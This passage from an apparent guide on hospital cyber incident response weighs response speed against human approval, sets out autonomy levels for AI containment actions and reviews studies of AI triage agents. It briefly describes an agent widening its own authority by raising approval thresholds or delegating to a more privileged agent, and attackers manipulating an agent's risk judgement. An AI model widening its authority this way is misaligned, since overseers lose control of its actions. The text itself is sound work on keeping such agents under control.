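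Neither company has a random sample. Mandiant's figures come from the intrusions it investigates, which are probably worse than average. Earlier editions of CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the August 2026 edition adds automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Any difference in speed between that edition and earlier ones may partly reflect the new counting method.

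### What AI has changed for attackers

The 2025 figures also predate a recent increase in AI-assisted attacks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, describes this increase. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software originally meant for authorised test attacks. Compared with people working without these tools, the AI agents worked faster, searched more exhaustively, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

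The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a CrowdStrike analyst describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent a target and very basic instructions. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to the database behind a website. That is the time it took to get in, so it is not comparable with a breakout time. For a hospital, how little effort such attacks take may matter as much as their speed. If attackers can try every hospital in a country, the same on-call manager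 may receive several calls in a night.

The NCSC's description of familiar weaknesses and cheap models may soon be out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the agency announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

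Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). As attacks get faster, an organisation may therefore need to respond faster without being able to rely on software to choose the response.

### Where the hospital's time goes

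The hospital can often save time without taking the decision away from a person. The figures below are invented. They cover the time from the first suspicious file change to the isolation of the patient-records server, with each step starting when the previous one ends.

| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Minutes with AI and an on-call deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the file changes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
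| Gathering evidence | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing the options | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaching the decision owner | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **95** | **45** | **30** |

AI saves 50 minutes by collecting the records and drafting the options. A better rota saves another 15 minutes by providing a deputy who answers within five minutes and has full authority to decide. Together these changes cut the response time by more than two-thirds. The manager or deputy still has ten minutes to decide, which was only about a tenth of the original total.

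The hospital could save a little more by doing some steps at the same time. If the SOC calls the deputy as soon as the alert arrives, the deputy can get to a computer while the AI system gathers the evidence, and the total falls to 25 minutes. The SOC will sometimes wake people for nothing, though, so it would have to reserve early calls for alerts on the most important machines.

Keeping a person involved, however, adds the time it takes to reach them as well as the ten minutes of deciding, because software that acted alone would not need to reach anyone. In the last column of the table, removing the person would save 15 minutes and halve the response time.

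The value of those 15 minutes depends on how the damage grows. Suppose ransomware encrypts 1 per cent of the patient records every minute. Cutting the response from 95 minutes to 30 saves 65 per cent of the records, and removing the person saves another 15 per cent. Each minute saves the same share of records in this case, so the hospital should start with the time it can save without losing a person's judgement.

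The result is different if the hospital must act before breakout. If software detects each of the ten invented attackers five minutes after they get in, a 95-minute response stops one before breakout, a 45-minute response stops two, and a 30-minute response stops three. Without a person, the response takes 15 minutes and stops six. Better preparation helps much less here, and the case for acting without waiting for a person is much stronger. The hospital would still have to weigh that benefit against the harm of isolating machines by mistake.

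Mandiant recommends treating routine malware alerts as signs of a coming hand-off and dealing with them before an attacker starts working by hand inside the network. This could avoid some of these choices. If the accounts workstation had raised a minor alert about a fake browser update on Friday afternoon, the provider's shift lead could have isolated the workstation then, without calling anyone at the hospital, and the question about the server might never have come up.

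The time spent deciding may also change, though the table keeps it at ten minutes. ASD's ACSC warns that AI that only adds information can increase workload and risk. If the AI system gathers evidence in four minutes but sends the manager forty pages of it, deciding might take 25 minutes, and the hospital would lose all the time it gained from the deputy.

A real hospital may find that its time goes to different steps. If its managers always answer at once but argue for an hour about who has authority, AI will do little to help. Industry targets are not much help in finding where the time goes. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes a long-standing rule that allows one minute to detect an attack, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate it. These times are goals rather than measurements of what teams achieve, and the rule sets no separate time for reaching the decision owner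 or for deciding.

The hospital should therefore record when the suspicious activity began, the alert appeared, the evidence was ready, someone first called the owner, the owner answered, the owner decided and the action took effect. It should keep figures for nights and weekends separate, because a manager who answers in two minutes on a Tuesday afternoon may take much longer at 02:10 on a Saturday. Serious incidents are rare, so the hospital will probably need rehearsals to collect useful numbers.

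### Why average response time is a poor target

Many organisations summarise all this in one number, the mean time to respond, which is convenient for a board report or a contract. However, the mean can fall a great deal while the response to serious attacks takes as long as before.

Suppose the SOC handles 1,000 alerts in a month. It spends 10 minutes on each of 990 minor alerts and 95 minutes on each of 10 serious ones, so the average is 10.85 minutes. If an AI system cuts the minor alerts to one minute each, the average falls by 82 per cent to 1.94 minutes, although every serious incident still takes 95 minutes. If the hospital instead cuts the serious incidents from 95 minutes to 30, the average falls by only 6 per cent to 10.2 minutes, so a manager judged on the average would choose the first project.

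Quick mistakes also improve the average. An analyst lowers it by closing an alert about a real attack after one minute. It also falls when software quickly isolates the patient-records server over a false alarm triggered by a backup program, because the average does not include the harm to patients. Every approval step raises the average, even if it prevents a mistake. A team under pressure to lower the average will therefore find reasons to remove approvals, and may also delay declaring an incident so that the clock starts later.

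This is a particular problem when an outside company runs the SOC. If the company is paid according to its average response time, it has a reason to close doubtful alerts and to ask for permission to isolate the server without calling anyone.

The average still has some use, because a sudden rise may mean that the SOC is short of staff or that a tool has stopped working. ASD's ACSC suggests asking AI vendors for evidence of mean times to detect and respond, along with false positives and false negatives, based on operational use rather than marketing claims. A hospital could likewise report its own team's wrong isolations and missed attacks next to its times.

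For serious incidents, the more useful figure is the share that the hospital contained before a deadline based on how quickly that kind of attack does harm. The hospital should also review the slowest cases individually, because an average hides them. It should probably not set a target for the time spent deciding. If that time fell from ten minutes to ten seconds, the average would improve, but most likely because the manager had stopped reading the evidence.

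## Decide which response actions need a person's decision

Waiting for a person delays the response by minutes, and that delay is easier to justify for some actions than for others. The hospital therefore has to decide whether to wait for a person separately for each action and each kind of machine. The same command may isolate an accounts workstation or the patient-records server, but the results are very different.

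The hospital can sort the actions as follows:

1. List each action the software could take, together with what it would act on.
2. Set aside the decisions that people keep however fast the attack is, such as paying a ransom.
3. For every other action, estimate what a mistake would cost and whether someone could undo it before the harm became serious.
4. Compare the time available with the time a competent person would need to review the action.
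5. Check whether anything other than the AI system can confirm its finding, and whether an attacker could have tampered with the evidence.
6. Assign the action to a person, to software, or to software with a person supervising, and record who made that choice.

The third step settles most cases. The difficult actions are urgent, costly and only partly reversible, like isolating the patient-records server.

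### Five criteria and five levels of autonomy

Ghanem turns questions like these into an explicit rule. He judges each action by five properties:

- Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. He considers this the most important property, because it turns an error into a cost.
- Time-criticality compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review.
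- Verifiability is whether something independent of the AI system can check the action. A conventional program with fixed rules is better for this than a second AI model.
- Exposure to manipulation is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defences themselves. At the hospital, an attacker might give ransomware the name of a well-known backup product.

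These properties determine the highest level of autonomy that Ghanem would allow. A person is in the loop at level 2, on the loop at level 3 and out of the loop at level 4.

| Level | What happens | When Ghanem allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | A person acts, perhaps using information from software | Always | An engineer unplugs a server |
| 1. Advisory | AI proposes, and a person decides and acts | Independent checks are weak, and either the consequence or the exposure is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
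| 2. Approved | AI prepares the action and carries it out once a person approves | The consequence is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review | Isolating a production system that nothing can restore automatically |
| 3. Bounded | AI acts within limits set in advance, while a person can stop it and later checks a sample | The action is easy to undo or to verify and too urgent for review, or it misses only one condition for level 4 | Blocking a network address for a fixed period |
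| 4. Full | AI acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | The undo is fast and automatic, the consequence is low, an independent check is strong and exposure is low | Removing duplicate alerts |

The rule is clear for simple actions, but its conditions can conflict. Isolating the patient-records server seems to qualify for level 3 because engineers can reconnect it quickly and an attack may leave no time for review. But the consequence is high, so the same action belongs at level 1 if the hospital has no good independent check on the AI system's finding. Ghanem does not explain which condition takes precedence. Because he treats the levels as maximums, the cautious reading is to use the lower one. An urgent action with weak verification could then never be automatic, even when waiting would make the loss certain.

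The rule also allows an urgent action at level 3 if it is easy to verify, even when nobody can undo it. That fits poorly with Ghanem's own argument that fast-acting software should take only reversible actions. A hospital that adopts the rule should probably require every level 3 action to be reversible.

Ghanem leaves each organisation to decide what counts as a high consequence or a low exposure, and acknowledges that this makes organisations hard to compare. Two hospitals could follow the rule and reach opposite answers about the same server. He also limits the framework to software, because actions on physical systems often cannot be reversed. Infusion pumps and other medical devices on the hospital's network would need to be handled separately.

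### What counts as undoable

Since so much depends on reversibility, the hospital needs a way to test for it. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser offers one in his Security Autonomy Matrix, published in August 2026 and summarised on the website of the training organisation SANS. The matrix is a table in which security leaders record what each AI agent may do, who answers for it and when the permission expires. It has five classes of action, because mistakes in each have different costs:

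- Read: a wrong read changes nothing, although it may expose sensitive data.
- Write: someone can reverse a wrong change, at some cost.
- Send: nobody can take back a message.
- Spend: an agent can use up a budget before anyone notices.
- Delete: the loss may be permanent.

Writes and deletes are the hardest actions to tell apart. Zeltser's test is to list every change an action makes within the system, then ask whether the agent could reverse each one there using only the authority it already has. The action is a write if the agent could reverse them all, and a delete if reversing any of them requires a backup or another saved copy.

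Isolating a computer passes this test because the agent can reconnect it through the same security product. Killing a process (stopping a running program) fails because, although the program may start again, whatever it held in memory is lost. Quarantining a file also fails, even though the security product keeps a copy. Zeltser counts that copy as a safeguard because the quarantine may be misconfigured or the product may already have discarded the file. If safeguards could change an action's class, a team could label a dangerous action reversible and never notice when the safeguard stopped working.

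The level of autonomy depends on more than the class. Zeltser would give an agent more freedom to restart a stuck web service, whose memory holds nothing of value, than to kill a program that an attacker may have planted. That program's memory may be the only evidence of what the attacker did. With ransomware, it may occasionally hold the key to unlock the files.

The test covers changes to computers but not their effects on the people who rely on them. Isolating the patient-records server is a write, and an engineer could reverse it in minutes. But if a doctor has meanwhile prescribed a drug without seeing the patient's allergies, reconnecting the server will not correct the prescription. To cover such cases, Zeltser also asks whether someone can reverse a mistake before its damage spreads. If not, a person should approve the action first. This second question matters more for the hospital,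 and the answer depends on what is happening on the ward as well as on the server.

Organisations have not always applied such tests consistently. IACD's *Low Regret Automated Response* (2018), from a US project on automated cyber defence, describes organisations that insisted on reviewing their own automated responses but let antivirus vendors take the same actions without review. The hospital's list should therefore include actions that its security products already take. The paper also recommends comparing the benefit of each automated action with the regret if it is wrong.

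### What official advice asks for

In their May 2026 guidance on AI agents, six agencies, including ASD's ACSC, ask for human approval of actions where mistakes would do serious harm, such as resetting systems, sending traffic out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, which an attacker would have good reason to make. For high-stakes actions, they suggest requiring both a person and several agents to agree.

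The agencies ask system designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, rather than leave that choice to the agent. This is sensible even if the agent usually judges risk well, because an attacker who can trick it into isolating the wrong server can probably also trick it into treating the isolation as low-risk and exempt from approval. The hospital should therefore keep its list of actions in software that the agent cannot change. The agencies would bar agents from changing their own privileges for the same reason.

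In its own guidance for security leaders, ASD's ACSC is stricter and asks for a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions". Almost every containment action changes the state of something, so this wording alone would require approval to isolate a single office workstation. But the centre also allows the narrow, reversible, preapproved actions described earlier. It probably intends that a decision owner can approve a class of actions beforehand, which would make the two positions compatible. For recovery, the centre asks for human approval of destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system or rolling back data.

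In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the centre's parent body, used a third wording, calling for approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions". Under that wording, isolating an ordinary workstation might need no approval. An auditor could pass or fail the same hospital depending on which wording they applied. Someone judging an organisation's policy should check that its definition of high impact covers harm from the response as well as from the attack.

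### Isolating a production computer

The sources disagree most clearly about isolating a production computer, one that live work depends on. Ghanem would let software isolate the computer under supervision if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and would otherwise require approval. Zeltser's sample table requires an analyst's approval for every isolation at first. After three months of accurate isolations, the agent could isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own, but isolating a server would still require approval from the person leading the response.

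*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) focuses on what the machine does and when. It uses an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. In the paper's example, an agent may isolate non-production machines by itself but needs approval from two people to act on customer-facing services. The agent also gives only advice, instead of containing threats automatically, during maintenance and data migrations or when it lacks current information about planned changes.

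One of their scenarios closely resembles the hospital's problem. An agent sees a program renaming files in bulk on an important application server, takes it for ransomware and isolates the server. The program is in fact part of an approved migration, and customers lose the service. In the illustrative audit, a person could have intervened in time and the rollback worked. The isolation still caused an outage, so being able to reverse it was not enough. (The scenario is a worked example, not a measurement from a real SOC.)

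A change calendar might have prevented that mistake, but it would not help with a backup program that nobody announced. The agent would find no backup in an up-to-date calendar and might become more confident that it was seeing ransomware. Kang and colleagues also make an exception that may allow production machines to be isolated temporarily when there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh evidence that systems are trustworthy. Mass file changes are a strong sign of ransomware, so at the hospital this exception could easily apply to the case where a person is most useful.

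The research prototype *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) uses a simpler division. It lets an agent take reversible containment measures after a second agent has checked them, and requires a person's decision for irreversible, high-stakes changes to the network. This division does not settle the hospital's case, because isolating the server is both reversible and high-stakes.

Security vendors tend to favour automation. Microsoft automatically isolates workstations when its software is confident that an attacker controls them. It maintains the threshold for isolation at 99 per cent precision, so about one isolation in a hundred would be wrong. That figure does not include attacks that the software misses. Isolation can leave selected services connected. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the company introduced the feature as a preview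 in May 2026, and that each isolation ends automatically after a set time.

So far this is close to what Ghanem and Zeltser would accept, but the defaults differ. Microsoft recommends fully automatic remediation for groups of devices and advises customers against excluding machines from automatic disruption, because exclusions weaken protection against sophisticated attacks. They do, but a hospital that excluded no machines would give up its main way of protecting fragile services from the response. More selective containment may be a better compromise. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*, Microsoft's product can contain critical machines based on their role instead of cutting them off completely.

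There is little evidence on how automatic containment performs in practice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated two days of alerts at a large technology company, including 73 attacks. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. When a language model could isolate machines or accounts and close alerts by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but only 17 attacks were contained. Two of the model's 16 daily containment actions hit harmless activity. A stricter confidence threshold reduced these mistakes only to 1.3 a day, out of 14 actions.

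No real analysts took part, since the simulator represented review as a delay, so the experiment cannot show how well people would judge these alerts. The model closed any alert that it confidently considered harmless, and Canale counts the attacks missed this way among the downsides of automation. This risk is easy to overlook because closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but if the attack is real, the attacker carries on undisturbed. The hospital should include closing alerts in its list of actions and require a person's decision when an alert involves an important machine.

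### When review is worth the delay

The disagreement is partly about numbers, so the hospital can make progress by estimating them. Let *p* again be the probability that the alert is a real attack. Let *C* be the cost of isolating the server wrongly, and *L* the loss from an attack that nobody stops, over and above the disruption that isolation would have caused anyway. Isolating without review costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and doing nothing costs *p* × *L*. Isolation is therefore better when

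*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wrong isolation costs $200,000 and an unchecked attack costs $1.8 million, the threshold is 10 per cent, as in the earlier calculation, which counted the disruption from isolation as part of *L*.

The next question is whether to ask a person before isolating. Let *k* be the share of wrong isolations that the reviewer stops, which the hospital would have to measure in tests. Let *r* be the loss per minute during a real attack, and *d* the delay in minutes. Review saves money when the server is not under attack and loses money when it is, so it pays when

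(1 − *p*) × *k* × *C* > *p* × *r* × *d*

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *k* is 0.8 and *r* is $3,000. The left side is 0.4 × 0.8 × $200,000, so review is worth $64,000. In the hospital's original process, *d* is the full 85 minutes between detection and action, so review costs $153,000. With AI preparing the evidence and a deputy on call, *d* is 20 minutes and review costs $36,000. The table adds the cost of the wrong isolations that the reviewer fails to stop.

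| Choice for the patient-records server | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Leave it connected | $1,080,000 |
| Isolate it at once | $80,000 |
| Ask a person, with an 85-minute delay | $169,000 |
| Ask a person, with a 35-minute delay (AI but no deputy) | $79,000 |
| Ask a person, with a 20-minute delay (AI and a deputy) | $52,000 |

With the slow process, there is a strong case for removing the person, because asking one costs more than twice as much as isolating at once. With AI alone, the two choices cost almost the same, and the better rota makes review clearly worthwhile. The reviewer's judgement is no better in the last row than in the third, but it costs less to use because the decision is reached faster.

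By the same calculation, the accounts workstation should be isolated at once. If a wrong isolation costs $500 and a real attack costs $100 a minute, the expected benefit of review is $160 and the expected cost of a 20-minute delay is $1,200. Review would be worthwhile only if the reviewer answered in under three minutes.

The answer also depends on how likely it is that the attack is real. Review of the server is worth its cost if that probability is below about 73 per cent with a 20-minute delay, or below 39 per cent with an 85-minute delay. If Microsoft's 99 per cent precision held for this server, review would be worth only $1,600 and would cost about $59,000. But Microsoft gives that figure for workstations, and the hospital should not assume that it holds for a server on which legitimate programs change thousands of files.

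These results assume that *C* is fixed, that losses grow steadily, and that the reviewer never blocks a correct isolation. The last assumption favors review the most. The formula also ignores the cost of the reviewer's time and compares review with software that isolates the server as soon as the alert appears.

Suppose instead that the reviewer sometimes mistakes a real attack for a backup program, and that the hospital then loses the full $1.8 million. With the 20-minute delay, review saves $28,000 before these mistakes are counted. Wrongly blocking about 2.7 per cent of correct isolations, or one in 37, cancels that saving. Few people could promise such accuracy at 02:10 on a Saturday. Mistakes are much less expensive if a refusal is only provisional. If the hospital checks again after an hour and then isolates the server, each mistake costs another $180,000, and the reviewer can wrongly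 block about a quarter of correct isolations before review costs more than it saves. A decision to leave a server connected should therefore include a time for the next check.

The estimated loss per minute may also be too low. At $3,000 a minute, an attack takes ten hours to do $1.8 million of damage. Ransomware that encrypted 1 per cent of the records every minute would do the same damage in 100 minutes, at $18,000 a minute. Review would then be worthwhile only if it took less than six minutes, and the hospital would do better to isolate the server at once.

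The formula may also overstate a reviewer's value by including work that software could do. Suppose the script described earlier, which recognises approved backup software, already prevents 60 per cent of wrong isolations, and a reviewer raises this to 80 per cent. The reviewer then saves only another $16,000, while the 15 minutes needed to reach them and get a decision cost $27,000. On these figures, the hospital should run the script and skip the review.

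The strongest reason for keeping a person is therefore probably that they can phone the ward and find out how much harm a wrong isolation would do, not that they are good at spotting false alarms. That harm varies from night to night, and the software may not have the information to estimate it. If intensive care is full and depends on the records, a wrong isolation might do the equivalent of $1 million of harm. Review would then be worth $320,000, enough to justify even the 85-minute delay.

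Many organisations will struggle to put such harms into dollars, and a rough scale may be enough to start with. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) rates each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The defender's penalty is the confidentiality rating when an attacker reads the machine's data, the integrity rating when an attacker changes it, and the availability rating when the defender shuts down an application. Restricting network access carries half the penalty of a shutdown. That assumption may suit a machine that can do useful work offline, but a patient-records server that no ward can reach may be no more useful than one that is switched off. The hospital should have clinical staff check the ratings.

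### Who decides each action

People should make some decisions regardless of the arithmetic. Paying a ransom is irreversible, may break sanctions law and funds further attacks. A public statement is just as hard to take back. Accepting the remaining risk means choosing what patients and staff will be exposed to, and the board is accountable for that choice. None of these decisions has to be made within seconds, so leaving them to people does little harm.

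An agent that widened its own authority would undermine every other limit on the list. Its record may support giving it more freedom, but someone outside the system has to judge that record. The same applies if the agent widens its authority indirectly, for example by raising the threshold at which its actions need approval or by asking a second agent with broader permissions to act for it.

Stopping a critical service is the hardest case, because delay can be expensive. If the chance of an attack on the patient-records server were 90 per cent, waiting 20 minutes for a person would cost the hospital $38,000 more on average than isolating the server at once. The hospital might still accept that cost, since its estimate of *C* leaves out much of what matters to patients. It can also reduce the loss by letting software take a smaller step first, such as briefly making the records read-only so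 doctors can still consult them. If that would be too slow or too weak, the decision owner can decide in advance what should happen. A person still makes the decision, but without knowing the circumstances of the particular incident.

The table gives one possible allocation for the hospital, with the decisions that stay with people in the last six rows.

| Action | Who decides | What the AI system may do |
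|---|---|---|
| Read logs and rank alerts | Chief operating officer, when granting access | Act without asking, within that access |
| Close an alert | Provider's analyst for important machines, software for minor alerts | Recommend a closure, or close minor alerts while an analyst checks a sample |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Software, with the provider's shift lead supervising | Act at once and let the block expire |
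| Isolate one office workstation | Software, with the provider's shift lead supervising | Act at once and tell the shift lead |
| Make the patient records read-only for a short time | Chief operating officer, in advance | Act at once and call the duty IT manager |
| Kill a suspicious program on a server | Duty IT manager | Save the program's memory, then propose the action |
| Disable many accounts at once | Duty IT manager and a second manager together | List the accounts and the people who would lose access |
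| Restore a server from backup | Duty IT manager | Check the backup and propose an order of recovery |
| Stop a critical service, for example by isolating the patient-records server | Duty IT manager or the on-call deputy | Gather evidence, recommend, and act on instruction |
| Disconnect the whole hospital from the internet | Chief executive | Estimate which services would fail |
| Pay a ransom | Chief executive, with the board | Estimate how long recovery would take without paying |
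| Disclose the incident | Head of compliance for regulators, chief executive for the public | Draft the text and check the times |
| Accept the remaining risk | Chief operating officer | List what remains unresolved |
| Widen the AI system's own authority | Chief operating officer | Supply its record, with no power to change its permissions |

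## Use AI to gather evidence and prepare the decision

Even when a person makes the decision, as with the patient-records server, the AI system that prepares it has a lot of influence. The duty IT manager will mostly see what the system has selected, so a mistake in the preparation can settle the decision before the manager considers it.

### Six steps that AI can shorten

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
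|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping alerts | Alerts from every tool, with machines, accounts and times | A few groups, each a possible incident | Two unrelated events end up in one group, or one attack is spread over several |
| Collecting records | A group of alerts and permission to read logs | The relevant entries and a list of the searches | The system treats missing logs as a sign of safety |
| Building a timeline | Entries from several machines | One list of events in order | A wrong clock puts an effect before its cause |
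| Testing explanations | The timeline and at least two possible causes | Evidence for and against each cause | The system looks only for evidence of the first cause |
| Drafting options | The likely causes, the permitted actions and the services that depend on each machine | Possible responses and their effects | The list leaves out waiting, or the effect on a ward |
| Drafting reports | Everything above and a record of what people decided | Drafts for leaders and regulators | The draft contains a plausible detail that no record supports |

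Grouping alerts matters because an attack usually leaves traces in several tools, none of which shows all of it. The hospital's alerts about the server and the accounts workstation probably belong together, since one program may be changing files on both machines. If they are grouped but unrelated, a harmless explanation for the workstation will wrongly seem to cover the server too.

AI probably helps most with collecting records. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. To investigate a typical alert, an analyst checked whether an outside address was known to be malicious, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine to a device, and matched the device to a person. Each lookup depended on the one before, and analysts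 spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The researchers built an AI agent that did the lookups and drafted a report. It could read records but could not change anything, and an analyst still closed every ticket.

Experienced analysts could use the agent during the last four months. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90 per cent of the cases where they used it. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the time per ticket, although this figure relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. Reuse doesn't prove that the output was right, and the agent isn't worth using if checking its work takes longer than doing the work by hand. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts cared most about whether they could verify the output easily, so the agent set out its evidence as an analyst would and later added screenshots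 of the pages it had consulted.

Missing records are harder to check because there is nothing to screenshot. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and had AI agents decide whether to close or escalate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and each missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches found no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour, or that a server never sent its logs to the SIEM. The hospital's system should therefore report "no suspicious logins in a complete log" and "no login records available" as different findings.

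Mixed time zones can cause less visible errors in a timeline. Suppose the server records events in universal time and the workstation uses local time, which is one hour ahead. Someone logs in to the workstation at 01:50 local time, and files on the server start changing at 02:05 local time, recorded as 01:05. A system that ignores the difference will place the login 45 minutes after the file changes instead of 15 minutes before, and may rule it out as the cause. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of how language models handle dates and times, lists incident reconstruction among the tasks that such errors could compromise. It is safer to convert the times with a conventional program and keep the original times beside the converted ones.

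### Testing explanations

The wording of a question can determine which explanation the AI system tests. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a test of security investigation from 25 training scenarios and found that many of the original questions assumed the answer. One was which address was responsible for a port scan (a search for openings in a network). They changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, which address was responsible. At the hospital, "How did the ransomware get in?" also assumes the answer, so a better question is "Which program is changing the files, and did anyone authorise it?", which allows for the possibility that it is the backup program.

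The test covered 11 models. The newest, from 2025, did much better than the earlier ones but still had plenty of room for improvement. However, Jajodia and colleagues assume that the evidence is intact and available, which isn't true when an attacker has deleted logs.

Tsegai and colleagues tested two ways of having the agent check its own work to catch hasty verdicts, and both reduced accuracy. One corrected 16 wrong verdicts but spoiled 79 correct ones, and the other corrected 25 but spoiled 132. In many cases the agent reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of looking for more.

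They then designed a system of four agents. One decides what evidence is needed and commits to a verdict, another runs the searches, and a third, which does not share the first agent's reasoning, challenges the verdict. The fourth judges between them. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one, and it can order another round of searches. The system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other methods.

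The improvement is large, but the test was narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two web-server rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, slightly fewer than the four agents missed, and caused no false alarms. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but it means the 3.1 per cent figure may not carry over to other networks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), which tested an agent on different incidents, the agent missed only 14 of 475 real incidents but rejected just 73 per cent of the false alarms. A hospital will have to test an agent on the hospital's own alerts to know how well it handles them.

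The hospital can borrow the idea of a separate challenge. For the server, it could assign one agent to argue that the program is ransomware and another to argue that it is a backup, and require both to cite records. If neither can find a record that distinguishes the two, the manager needs to know that.

AI can invent details when it drafts incident reports. Banstola and colleagues cite research by Kramer and colleagues, who worked with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that AI wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. When analysts worked on the summaries too, AI could save effort and make them easier to read. According to the description of a session at Blue Team Con (2026), a security conference, one fabricated timeline entry may lead responders to clean up an attack that never happened while the real one continues. Rule-based software can catch some fabrications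 by checking that every address, file name and time in a draft appears in the record the draft cites. It can't detect omissions, so someone who worked on the incident still has to read the draft.

### The Microsoft trial

The most careful evidence on how analysts use an AI system's conclusions concerns phishing, in which an email tries to trick someone into revealing a password or opening malicious software. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tests an AI agent that sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

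The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. To test how analysts would respond to mistakes, Bono reversed some of the agent's verdicts and attached plausible but false reasons. Each participant then received 25 emails. The agent's verdict was correct for 23 of them (four malicious and 19 harmless). The other two were a malicious email labeled harmless and a harmless email labeled malicious.

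Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group, with 52 analysts, saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "aware" group, with 56 analysts, saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the supposedly malicious emails first. Bono told them that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its harmless verdicts were correct.
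- The "blind" group, with 59 analysts, saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without verdicts, reasons or any mention of AI.

Participants who made an honest effort earned at least $35, and the fastest and most accurate earned up to $85. A correct answer was worth four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

Bono calculated that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The aware group read all 25 emails, but the calculation assumes they read only those the agent called malicious, because the real product closes the rest by itself. Only about one in eight of the original emails was malicious, so removing the harmless ones leaves a queue with roughly eight times the proportion of malicious emails, and analysts would find more per minute even if they worked no faster. By comparing the aware and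 blind groups, Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the shorter queue and 17 per cent to the agent's verdicts and reasons. On more pessimistic assumptions, with 20 per cent of emails malicious and a less accurate agent, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

The formula for analysts with the agent is

malicious emails found per minute = π × *a* / *T*

where π is the share of flagged emails that really are malicious, *a* is the share of those that the analyst confirms, and *T* is the average number of minutes per flagged email. Malicious emails that the agent wrongly closes do not appear in it. An agent that closed half of all malicious emails would get the same score, as long as the ones it flagged were just as accurate.

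Bono separately measured the share of malicious emails that analysts caught. The control group caught 79 per cent. Analysts with a perfect agent would have caught 88 per cent, and those with an agent that missed one malicious email in five would have caught 70 per cent. Bono reports no statistically significant difference between 70 and 79 per cent and concludes that the extra speed does not reduce protection. That conclusion seems too strong for groups of this size. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the estimated fall was 4 percentage points, more than the 3 points Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change.

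The planted errors are the most useful part of the trial for deciding what to hand over:

| The agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Shown the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Confirmed it | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Also called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | Confirmed it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |

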